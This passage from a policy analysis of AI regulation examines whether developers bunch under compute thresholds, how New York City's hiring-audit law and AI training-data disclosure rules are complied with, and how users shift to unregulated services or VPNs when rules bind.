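The law may still cover a developer that stays under a compute threshold by training a student model from a hidden teacher. Harned described this route in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, while California was still debating an earlier bill, and pointed out that the EU can also classify models by their benchmark performance. A student nearly as good as its teacher would be an obvious candidate for that classification.

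The Commission could draw two further arguments from the guidelines. First, a model counts as being on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product it sells, which might describe the teacher. Second, the guidelines mention distillation as a technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Since all later work by the same provider counts as part of the same model, the Commission could argue that teacher and student are one model. That would be hard to reconcile with the exclusion for teachers, and the guidelines don't resolve the conflict.

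Pistillo and Villalobos add that the route depends on whether regulators check for models that a developer never releases.

### How tax researchers measure bunching

Economists have a well-tested method for measuring whether people adjust their behavior in response to a legal threshold. It works best for a "notch", a threshold where going slightly over brings a large extra burden. A compute threshold is a notch because exceeding it by even one FLOP triggers the full set of duties.

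The researcher sorts cases into narrow bins by size and counts the cases in each. She then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the line, where behaviour may have changed. The curve serves as the counterfactual for those bins. If *n* is the actual count in a bin and *c* is the count on the curve, then

excess below the line = sum of (*n* − *c*) over the bins just below it

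missing cases above the line = sum of (*c* − *n*) over the bins just above it.

Here is how this might look for a large, invented set of models. Each bin is about 26 percent wider than the one before it, because model sizes vary by large factors.

| Training computation (10²⁴ FLOP) | Smooth curve | Actual count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.3–7.9 | 42 | 43 |
| 7.9–10 | 40 | 66 |
| 10–12.6 | 38 | 16 |
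| 12.6–15.8 | 36 | 32 |
| 15.8–20 | 34 | 34 |

The bin just below the threshold has 26 more models than expected, and the two bins above it have 22 and 4 fewer, which also adds up to 26. The match suggests that developers moved 26 models from above the threshold to below it.

If developers scale models down to stay under a threshold, there should be both an excess of models just below it and a gap just above it. An excess alone could have an ordinary cause, such as a popular model size that happens to fall just below the threshold. If there is only a gap, developers could have cancelled models or kept them out of Europe.

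Even in tax data, many people don't respond to thresholds. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied Pakistani taxpayers whose tax bills jumped at certain incomes. Incomes bunched clearly below these thresholds, but many people earned just above them and would have kept more money by earning less. Tax researchers can detect such patterns because they often have hundreds of thousands of returns with exact incomes.

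### What the data on AI models show

Data on AI models are far worse. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It gave numerical estimates for 25 of them. Nine of those estimates are between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten are between 2 and 4 × 10²⁵, and six are larger.

There is no visible gap just above the 10²⁵ threshold. Six of the 25 models are between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10²⁵, where developers could most easily have stayed below the threshold. This is weak evidence against bunching, because the list predates the systemic-risk duties. Developers could at most have expected those duties, and some of the models, including GPT-4, are older than the final text of the Act. The list is more useful for showing model sizes before the rule took effect.

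Epoch AI searched specifically for models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so its data on models just below it are incomplete. It did find several, including Meta's Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴. A few months after Llama 3 70B, Meta released a 405-billion-parameter model from the same family that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold, which suggests that the smaller model was not an attempt to stay under it.

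Other developers have openly crossed the threshold too. Inflection AI announced that Inflection-2 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the threshold at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 33 by about the middle of 2025. These counts show that the threshold didn't stop developers from building large models, but we can infer little from them about the few developers whose plans were close to it.

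Those few would be hard to detect in any case. Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts 38 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a 20 percent cut in compute would bring only about 4 of them below 10²⁵. If the developers of all 4 made the cut, the number of models in the band just below the threshold would rise from about 4 to about 8, but a count that averages 4 often varies by 2 either way through chance alone. If only half of the developers responded, the increase would be too small to distinguish from chance.

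This calculation also assumes that researchers know each model's exact training computation, but Erben and colleagues found that among leading developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's computation from its benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose computation was known, it wrongly placed two above the threshold, estimating Qwen 2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Llama 3 70B at 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out, which is several times the number that bunching could plausibly move.

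The European Commission will have better figures, but mostly for models above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers must report the computation used to train those models to two significant figures, but send no such notification for models below the threshold. A bunching estimate needs figures from both sides of the threshold. The Commission's AI Office could collect the figures for models below it, because the Act requires most providers of smaller general-purpose models to document their training computation and show it to the Office on request.

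### Commercial reasons to use less computation

Even a clear cluster of models below the threshold wouldn't prove that developers were avoiding the law, because they also want to spend less on computation. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $7–10 million, though prices and methods have changed since.

The larger saving from a smaller model often comes after release. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters will process 10¹⁵ tokens for its users. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 40 times the EU's threshold for training compute. Halving the model's size would save 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with that many users therefore has a strong reason to distil a small model from a large one, whether or not any law counts the large model's training compute towards the small model's total.

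OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a flagship model that probably took less training compute than its predecessor, though OpenAI hasn't published the figure. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger initial training run. OpenAI's prices also suggest a commercial motive. At launch, it charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5.

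Compute thresholds explain this decrease poorly. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-5 was very probably still above 10²⁵, so the reduction wouldn't have exempted OpenAI from the European duties. OpenAI also had no duty at 10²⁶ to avoid when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, because the federal threshold was no longer in force and California hadn't yet adopted its own. OpenAI might have anticipated a state law, but the commercial explanation accounts for the decrease without assuming that it did.

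The same uncertainty about motive will arise for models that end up just under a threshold. If a regulator found a student model at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and asked why the developer chose that size, the developer could truthfully answer that small models are cheaper to run. Internal planning documents might show whether the developer also meant to avoid the threshold, which can't be determined from the model's size alone.

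Some developers have more to gain than others from staying below a threshold. With the exponent Pistillo and Villalobos use to relate computation to test loss, cutting a run from 1.25 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises the loss by about 3 percent. Cutting it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises the loss by about 40 percent, which no company competing for the best model would accept. A few million dollars of evaluations and security work would also be a large cost for a firm that spends $10 million on training. If bunching occurs, it should therefore appear among mid-sized developers, whose models get less attention than OpenAI's or Google's.

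Experiments have shown that developers can get more capability out of less training computation, and the EU's counting rules leave out part of the computation. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued in 2024 that the EU's threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. The incentive is real, but there is no well-documented case of a developer acting on it, so the claim that developers do is still a prediction. The lack of a case isn't strong evidence that it doesn't happen, because the public data couldn't reveal a handful of such models if they existed.

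## Do disclosure and audit rules produce information or minimal compliance?

Several AI laws try to reduce secrecy about AI systems by making companies publish what they know, and some also make companies pay for an independent audit. These laws have produced few documents so far, and the least detailed ones tend to come from the largest companies. But critics often underestimate how hard it is to establish how much of the missing information is due to avoidance.

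### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best-studied case is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

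The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Under that law, an employer can use a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the number.

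In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices in all. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

These counts probably miss some documents. Employers may send the notice to applicants by email or post, and the students would not have seen those notices because they did not apply for any jobs. When the researchers wrote to employers afterwards, the replies revealed two audits that the students had missed. The sample consists mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops.

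### What a missing notice means

Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would have to audit it. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

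An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law. But it may instead use no such tool, give the tool's scores too little weight for the law to apply, or have stopped using the tool in New York. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term that describes what the public knows about an employer rather than what the employer has done.

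Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. That employer complied with the law without producing any information. Whether its candidates are better off depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

Without knowing how many employers the law covers, we can't calculate a compliance rate. Let *s* be the share of the 267 employers that use a covered tool. If only those employers post audits, the share of them that complied is

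14 / (267 × *s*).

The compliance rate depends on how many of the employers use a covered tool. It is about 10 percent if half of them do, 26 percent if a fifth do, and 100 percent if only 5.2 percent do. These figures assume that every employer that posted an audit had to, but one published its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

Law360 therefore went beyond the evidence when it reported that the study found that most of the city's employers "have opted out of complying". Reid Skibell, a lawyer it quotes, makes the more defensible point that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it.

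Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, got similar results from a longer search. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Some covered employers have therefore probably not published audits, although a program that only stores applications would not fall under the law.

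There is better evidence that some employers withhold bad results. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. If those clients kept using the tool in New York, they broke the law. We can't judge how common the practice is from interviews with people who sell audits, but they described something that a search of websites could never detect.

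### What the published audits leave out

A published audit can also provide very little information about a tool. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found problems including missing demographic data and unclear ways of combining data.

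Missing data can change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.84. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and 30 of them advanced. If half of these applicants were women, and only 10 of those women advanced compared with 20 of the men, the true ratio is

(52 / 150) / (70 / 150) ≈ 0.74.

The example is invented, but Gerchick and colleagues found that the audited tools could often fall below 0.8 once they allowed for missing data.

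The rules also let a software vendor pool data from several employers into one audit. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women advance for one job, and the numbers are reversed for another. Each job has a ratio of 0.5 for the disadvantaged sex, but in the pooled data 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women advance, so the published ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that official guidance on Local Law 144 doesn't address how combined ratios can differ from ratios for individual positions.

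Employers can do all of this while following the rules. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20 percent of impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. He judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

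Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The 17 potential violations are therefore evidence about the quality of posted audits, not about the employers that posted none.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help only partly, because a rejected candidate usually doesn't know whether software scored her application or how much weight the employer gave the score.

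The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relies on complaints, and candidates can't see the practice, so it wouldn't have much evidence either way. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to study why so few people complain.

The department could probably do more with its existing powers. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it could do so. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) says that the head of the department can issue subpoenas. The department could use a subpoena to find out how an employer uses its software, which would resolve null compliance for that employer.

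The department has refused to search for violations, but that may change now that it has a new head, more money and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026 it announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, though that case concerned delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces, so employers may soon face closer scrutiny.

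Other states are copying parts of the New York approach. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Connecticut will require notices, but not bias audits, from October 2027. Connecticut's law applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which again gives employers room to decide that they are exempt.

### What developers disclose about training data

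California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act both require developers to describe the data they used to train their models. Authors and artists want this information to find out whether a developer used their work.

AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to disclose a "high-level summary" of their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* explains that the summary must cover the data's sources, owners and volume, how the developer collected and processed it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies well beyond the largest developers, and may cover companies that materially modify somebody else's model, according to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

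OpenAI and Anthropic both posted training data disclosures under a California law in January. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes them as broad and general, close to the law's phrase "high-level summary" but well short of details about particular datasets. This looks like minimal compliance, though it isn't clear what full compliance would be. The law doesn't define "high-level," so it's unclear whether a developer can describe a source as "publicly available web pages" without naming any owners.

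xAI sued over this vagueness and also argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. An article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, cites legal commentators who think the trade-secret argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic complied without revealing anything sensitive. But if developers can comply this way, copyright owners may not learn much from the disclosures.

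EU rules are more specific. Developers of general-purpose models have to fill in a template from the European Commission's AI Office, with separate sections on public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, they have to name the largest sites and can't just list the source as "the web".

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four completed templates, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It also assesses a similarly structured document that Microsoft had published for its Phi-4 model.

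The missing summaries are easier to interpret than New York's missing notices because an outsider can usually tell whether a summary is overdue. Release dates are public, and models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary straight away, while older ones have until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues note that many of the major developers had released updated models without one. But the AI Office couldn't enforce the duty until August 2026, so the search covers a period when the duty was binding but nobody could punish a breach. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

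Blankvoort and colleagues checked each document against up to 242 items, such as whether it names the provider and whether it gives a contact. They scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. "Transparency" covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the document is, and "usefulness" covers how easily people can find and understand the information.

| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
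| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field of the template and marked the ones that didn't apply. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, referred readers to separate papers for its public datasets when it should have described them in the summary. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question. It also left out the section on user data. However, Microsoft never called the document an AI Act summary, so it may not have meant it as one.

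The scores mostly measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template asks little about such data. An outsider can check a summary against the training data only if the developer has released that data, and most large companies haven't. One researcher scored each document and another reviewed the scores, so the lack of disagreement between them is weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

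The developers in the table are also unusual, since most are small or open projects that have little to hide and gain credibility from openness. They show that the template is workable, but they are a poor guide to what a company with pending copyright lawsuits will write.

### Binding duties and room for discretion

The next table compares these laws with SB 53, the California frontier-model law mentioned earlier. All four impose binding duties. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but companies must provide the training-data summary whether or not they sign the code.

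| Law | What the company must publish | What it can decide for itself | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local Law 144 | Audit summary and notice to candidates | Whether its tool counts | $1,500 per violation per day |
| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | How much detail to give | None specified |
| SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | What the framework promises | $1 million per violation |
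| EU AI Act | Training-data summary on the official template | How fully to answer some questions | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

AB 2013 doesn't specify who should enforce it, as Conventus Law points out. SB 53 is stricter on paper. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and lets California's Attorney General sue those that don't. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and a company that could pay $1 million for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. For example, it can commit to running tests "where appropriate", which is a very hard commitment to break.

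### Why saying little can pay

A company that publishes more than it has to can give its opponents evidence. If an employer posts an impact ratio of 0.6, a rejected candidate could use it in a discrimination suit. Local Law 144 doesn't protect employers from this, and Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that not publishing is less risky.

The maximum fine for one violation that lasts a year is 365 × $1,500 = $547,500. Suppose publishing a bad audit would add a 2 percent chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $400,000. Publishing is then the cheaper choice only if the chance of the maximum fine is above 400,000 / 547,500, or about 73 percent. The lawsuit figures are invented, but with the enforcement that the Comptroller described, the real chance of any fine was surely far lower. (The fine could also be larger, because the law doesn't specify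 whether each job posting or each applicant counts as a separate violation.)

Wright and colleagues argue that a federal or private lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines. The federal settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for only $365,000, so their argument depends mostly on larger private suits. The federal risk also fell in April 2025, when President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. If employers withheld unfavourable audits mainly because they feared federal agencies, more of them should have published such audits since then. Gerchick and colleagues' dataset ends too early to test this.

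AI developers face a similar choice. If a developer names a dataset of pirated books, the authors know whom to sue, while a vague summary carries no penalty under AB 2013 unless somebody finds a way to enforce the law. A developer may also be vague for innocent reasons. Its training data may come from millions of websites, and a competitor could learn a lot from a precise list.

### Evidence that disclosure and audits can work

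Disclosure rules have changed behaviour in other fields. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead examined violations by 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could publicise it in other ways. Bennear and Olmstead estimate that the mailing requirement reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 percent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

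This is strong evidence that publicity alone can matter, since the limits on contaminants applied to small suppliers too. It is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment, because large and small suppliers differ in other ways. The conditions were also much more favourable to disclosure than those in New York, because every water supplier knows that the rule applies to it and the report compares measurements with legal limits.

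*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a randomised experiment on pollution audits, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

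The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. But it does show that largely worthless audits became informative when auditors no longer depended on the companies they audited. Employers in New York still choose and pay their auditors. An honest audit in Gujarat could also lead the regulator to punish a factory for exceeding the limit, whereas Local Law 144 sets no such limit for employers.

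## When AI rules bind, does use move to providers and places they do not reach?

Users of a regulated AI service can leave it for one that the rule doesn't reach. Climate economists have a similar problem when a carbon tax in one country leads factories elsewhere to produce more. They measure it with the *leakage rate*:

leakage rate = rise in unregulated activity / fall in regulated activity.

Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the rule. If a rule leads 100 people to give up a regulated chatbot, and 40 of them take up an unregulated one, the leakage rate is 40 percent.

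In this example, 60 fewer people use chatbots, but harm may have risen. Suppose the regulated chatbot caused one unit of harm per user and the unregulated one causes three. The rule then removes 100 units of harm and adds 40 × 3 = 120. In general, harm among the people who leave rises if the alternative is more than 1/L times as harmful as the service they left, where L is the leakage rate. That threshold is 10 with 10 percent leakage, 2.5 with 40 percent, and 1.25 with 80 percent.

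The rule can also reduce harm to the people who stay. If another 900 people keep using the regulated chatbot, and the rule makes it 5 percent less harmful to each of them, that prevents 45 units of harm, more than the 20 added by those who left. A complete ban has no such benefit because it leaves nobody using the regulated chatbot.

Research on Reddit shows that people who move can end up somewhere worse. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reviews studies of communities that Reddit restricted or banned. When members of The_Donald and Incels moved to their own websites, participation fell, but some of the content became more extreme. This may be partly because the most committed members were the most likely to move, so it doesn't prove that the new sites changed anyone. After Reddit banned two hateful communities in 2015, former members who stayed on the site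 used much less hate speech.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. The service returned in late April. The suspension was sudden and affected only one country, which makes it a useful natural experiment.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured the change in Italian users' activity between the four working days before the ban and the first four after it. They subtracted the change among users in Austria, France and Spain over the same days to remove anything that affected all four countries.

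The ban had no significant effect on output overall, except that Italian users became less likely to close "issues", which are logged bugs or tasks. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the average. Less experienced users became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with an average of 23 percent, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting beginners' time, or that ChatGPT was a distraction.

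Their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead reported that output fell by around 50 percent over two business days. That figure came from a smaller sample of about 8,000 users and measured only the likelihood of publishing a new software release, among users who had listed an employer or other organisation. Three broader measures of activity for the same users showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50 percent figure is not a good guide to what the ban did.

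Another study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. This conflicts with the later result from Kreitmeir and Raschky, perhaps because the two studies cover different users and measure output differently. *Beyond Code* points out that its estimate averages over people who lost access and people who got around the ban. If a quarter of the developers kept their access and were just as productive as before, for example, the rest would have lost 8.7 / 0.75 = 11.6 percent.

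Some Italians looked for ways around the ban. The usual tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so that the user appears to be there. On the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated they would have been without it, based on other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations. Use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

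The drop in searches and the lack of an effect on output could both be explained by Italians regaining access to ChatGPT by the end of the week, but searches would also drop if people gave up, and output would also hold steady if ChatGPT hadn't helped much to begin with. Developers also still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, which would have limited their use in offices.

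Nobody can calculate a leakage rate from these studies, because they don't record how many Italians used ChatGPT or its competitors before and during the ban. They are also about the first days of a four-week suspension, and a permanent ban would give companies a much stronger reason to find another supplier.

### Age checks on adult websites

The best measurements of leakage from an online rule come from outside AI. Since January 2023, 25 American states have required adult websites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from nearly all of these states, while its main competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Researchers can therefore compare sites that complied with sites that didn't.

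In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google search data from states without age verification laws to estimate how searches would have developed in states with the laws if they had not passed them. After three months, searches in the states with the laws were 51 percent lower than expected for Pornhub, 48.1 percent higher for XVideos, and 23.6 percent higher for VPNs.

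The first two figures are percentages of different bases, so they don't show that nearly everyone who gave up Pornhub went to XVideos. According to the study's preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Pornhub used to get about three times as many searches as XVideos. For every 100 Pornhub searches there were about 33 for XVideos, so Pornhub lost 51 and XVideos gained about 16 (0.481 × 33). The leakage rate between these two sites is therefore 16 / 51, or about 31 percent.

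Search data miss people who reach a site by typing its address or using a bookmark, although worldwide searches for both sites follow their traffic fairly closely (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84). The data don't include ages, so they can't show whether the laws affected the minors they are meant to protect. Google also locates a search by its IP address. If someone in Texas connects through a VPN server in California, the search counts as Californian, which exaggerates the fall in Texas.

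*Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) found that the increase in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks. Searches don't measure use, though. People may have kept using VPNs after the increase ended, because someone who has installed one has no need to search for it again.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It uses browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. Each user's location comes from their panel registration, so turning on a VPN doesn't change it. Before the restrictions, users spent an average of 2.39 minutes a week per device on the top 25 adult sites that later complied. The next table shows what happened to this time in the second month.

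| Response | Minutes per device per week | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed on complying sites, probably through a VPN | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

The leakage rate depends on how we classify the VPN users. If they still count as users of a regulated site, regulated activity fell by 0.98 minutes and unregulated activity rose by 0.49, so the rate is 50 percent. But a Texan who reaches Pornhub through California doesn't go through an age check. If that time counts as unregulated, the rate is (1.41 + 0.49) / 2.39, or about 80 percent. The 50 percent figure is the right one for measuring how much business Pornhub's competitors gained, but the 80 percent figure is better for judging whether the laws achieved their purpose.

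Neither figure includes the 2.29 minutes a week that devices were already spending on sites that never complied. Total time on the top 25 sites fell by only about 10 percent, mainly because the laws never took effect on half of the market. This failure of enforcement would have happened even if no user had adapted.

Brown and colleagues had data on visits to more than 200,000 adult sites, and found no meaningful movement to those outside the top 25. Nearly all the people who switched went to XVideos or XNXX, not to the obscure and more dangerous websites that critics often warn such laws push people towards.

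A weakness of the study is that it infers VPN use from the time people continued to spend on blocked sites. Its panel also misses private browsing, and 87 percent of its devices are desktop computers, although most people visit these sites on phones. The panel contains no minors, and the indirect evidence about them is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers got around the blocks too. But computers in homes with children showed a larger fall than those in homes without, which suggests the opposite.

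Pornhub says its UK visits fell by 77 percent after age checks became compulsory there in July 2025. TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reports that Pornhub's owner, Aylo, told the BBC that people had moved to sites that ignore the law. Aylo has an interest in saying so, but the American evidence makes the claim plausible. If Pornhub identifies UK visitors by internet address, part of the fall also comes from people who still visit the site through a VPN.

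These results only partly apply to AI. A VPN gets past a chatbot's location block as easily as a website's, and a person who wants help with an email can switch chatbots in a minute. But AI companies can ask for a phone number or a payment card, which a VPN doesn't supply, and someone who has talked to the same AI companion for a year may not accept a different one.

### What is known about users of AI

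For most kinds of AI use there is no comparable measurement, and the evidence is often a few anecdotes.

Character.AI, a website where people chat with invented characters, ended open-ended conversations for under-18s on 25 November 2025. The company made this decision while facing lawsuits from parents, according to the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, and no law required it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the site, calls its enforcement of age restrictions weak because it is easy to sign up with a false age. The study reports only "anecdotally" that young people still get in.

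Teenagers who do leave have plenty of alternatives. The Indian Express' *What teens are doing with those role-playing chatbots* describes a boy who started on an app called Talkie at 13, went on to Character.AI, and sometimes used PolyBuzz for more sexually explicit characters. No rule prompted these moves, so his story shows that substitutes exist but not how many teenagers turned to them after November 2025. It may now be too late to find out from Character.AI's own numbers, because the company filed for bankruptcy in autumn 2026 (KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026)) and users may have left for that reason.

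China offers a much bigger test. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a rule taking effect in July 2026 led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI companion apps. Users described their grief, but that doesn't show where they went next. App-store rankings and VPN traffic from that month could help to find out, if somebody collected them.

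In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs. Several of the sites later went offline, but no one seems to have published data on how many of their visitors went to similar sites.

In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media found that users had uploaded about 5,000 of the banned models to another platform, Hugging Face. This is good evidence of leakage, but the count covers models, not the images people made with them, and the ban was a private company's rule.

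Samsung restricted chatbots in May 2023 after employees pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, and other large companies set similar restrictions. Surveys suggest that workers often use AI tools their employers haven't approved. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, 78 percent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. But many of their employers may have had no rule against it, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells AI tools that employers can approve instead. To learn whether a ban changed anything, a researcher would need to follow the same workers before and after it, which a one-time survey can't do.

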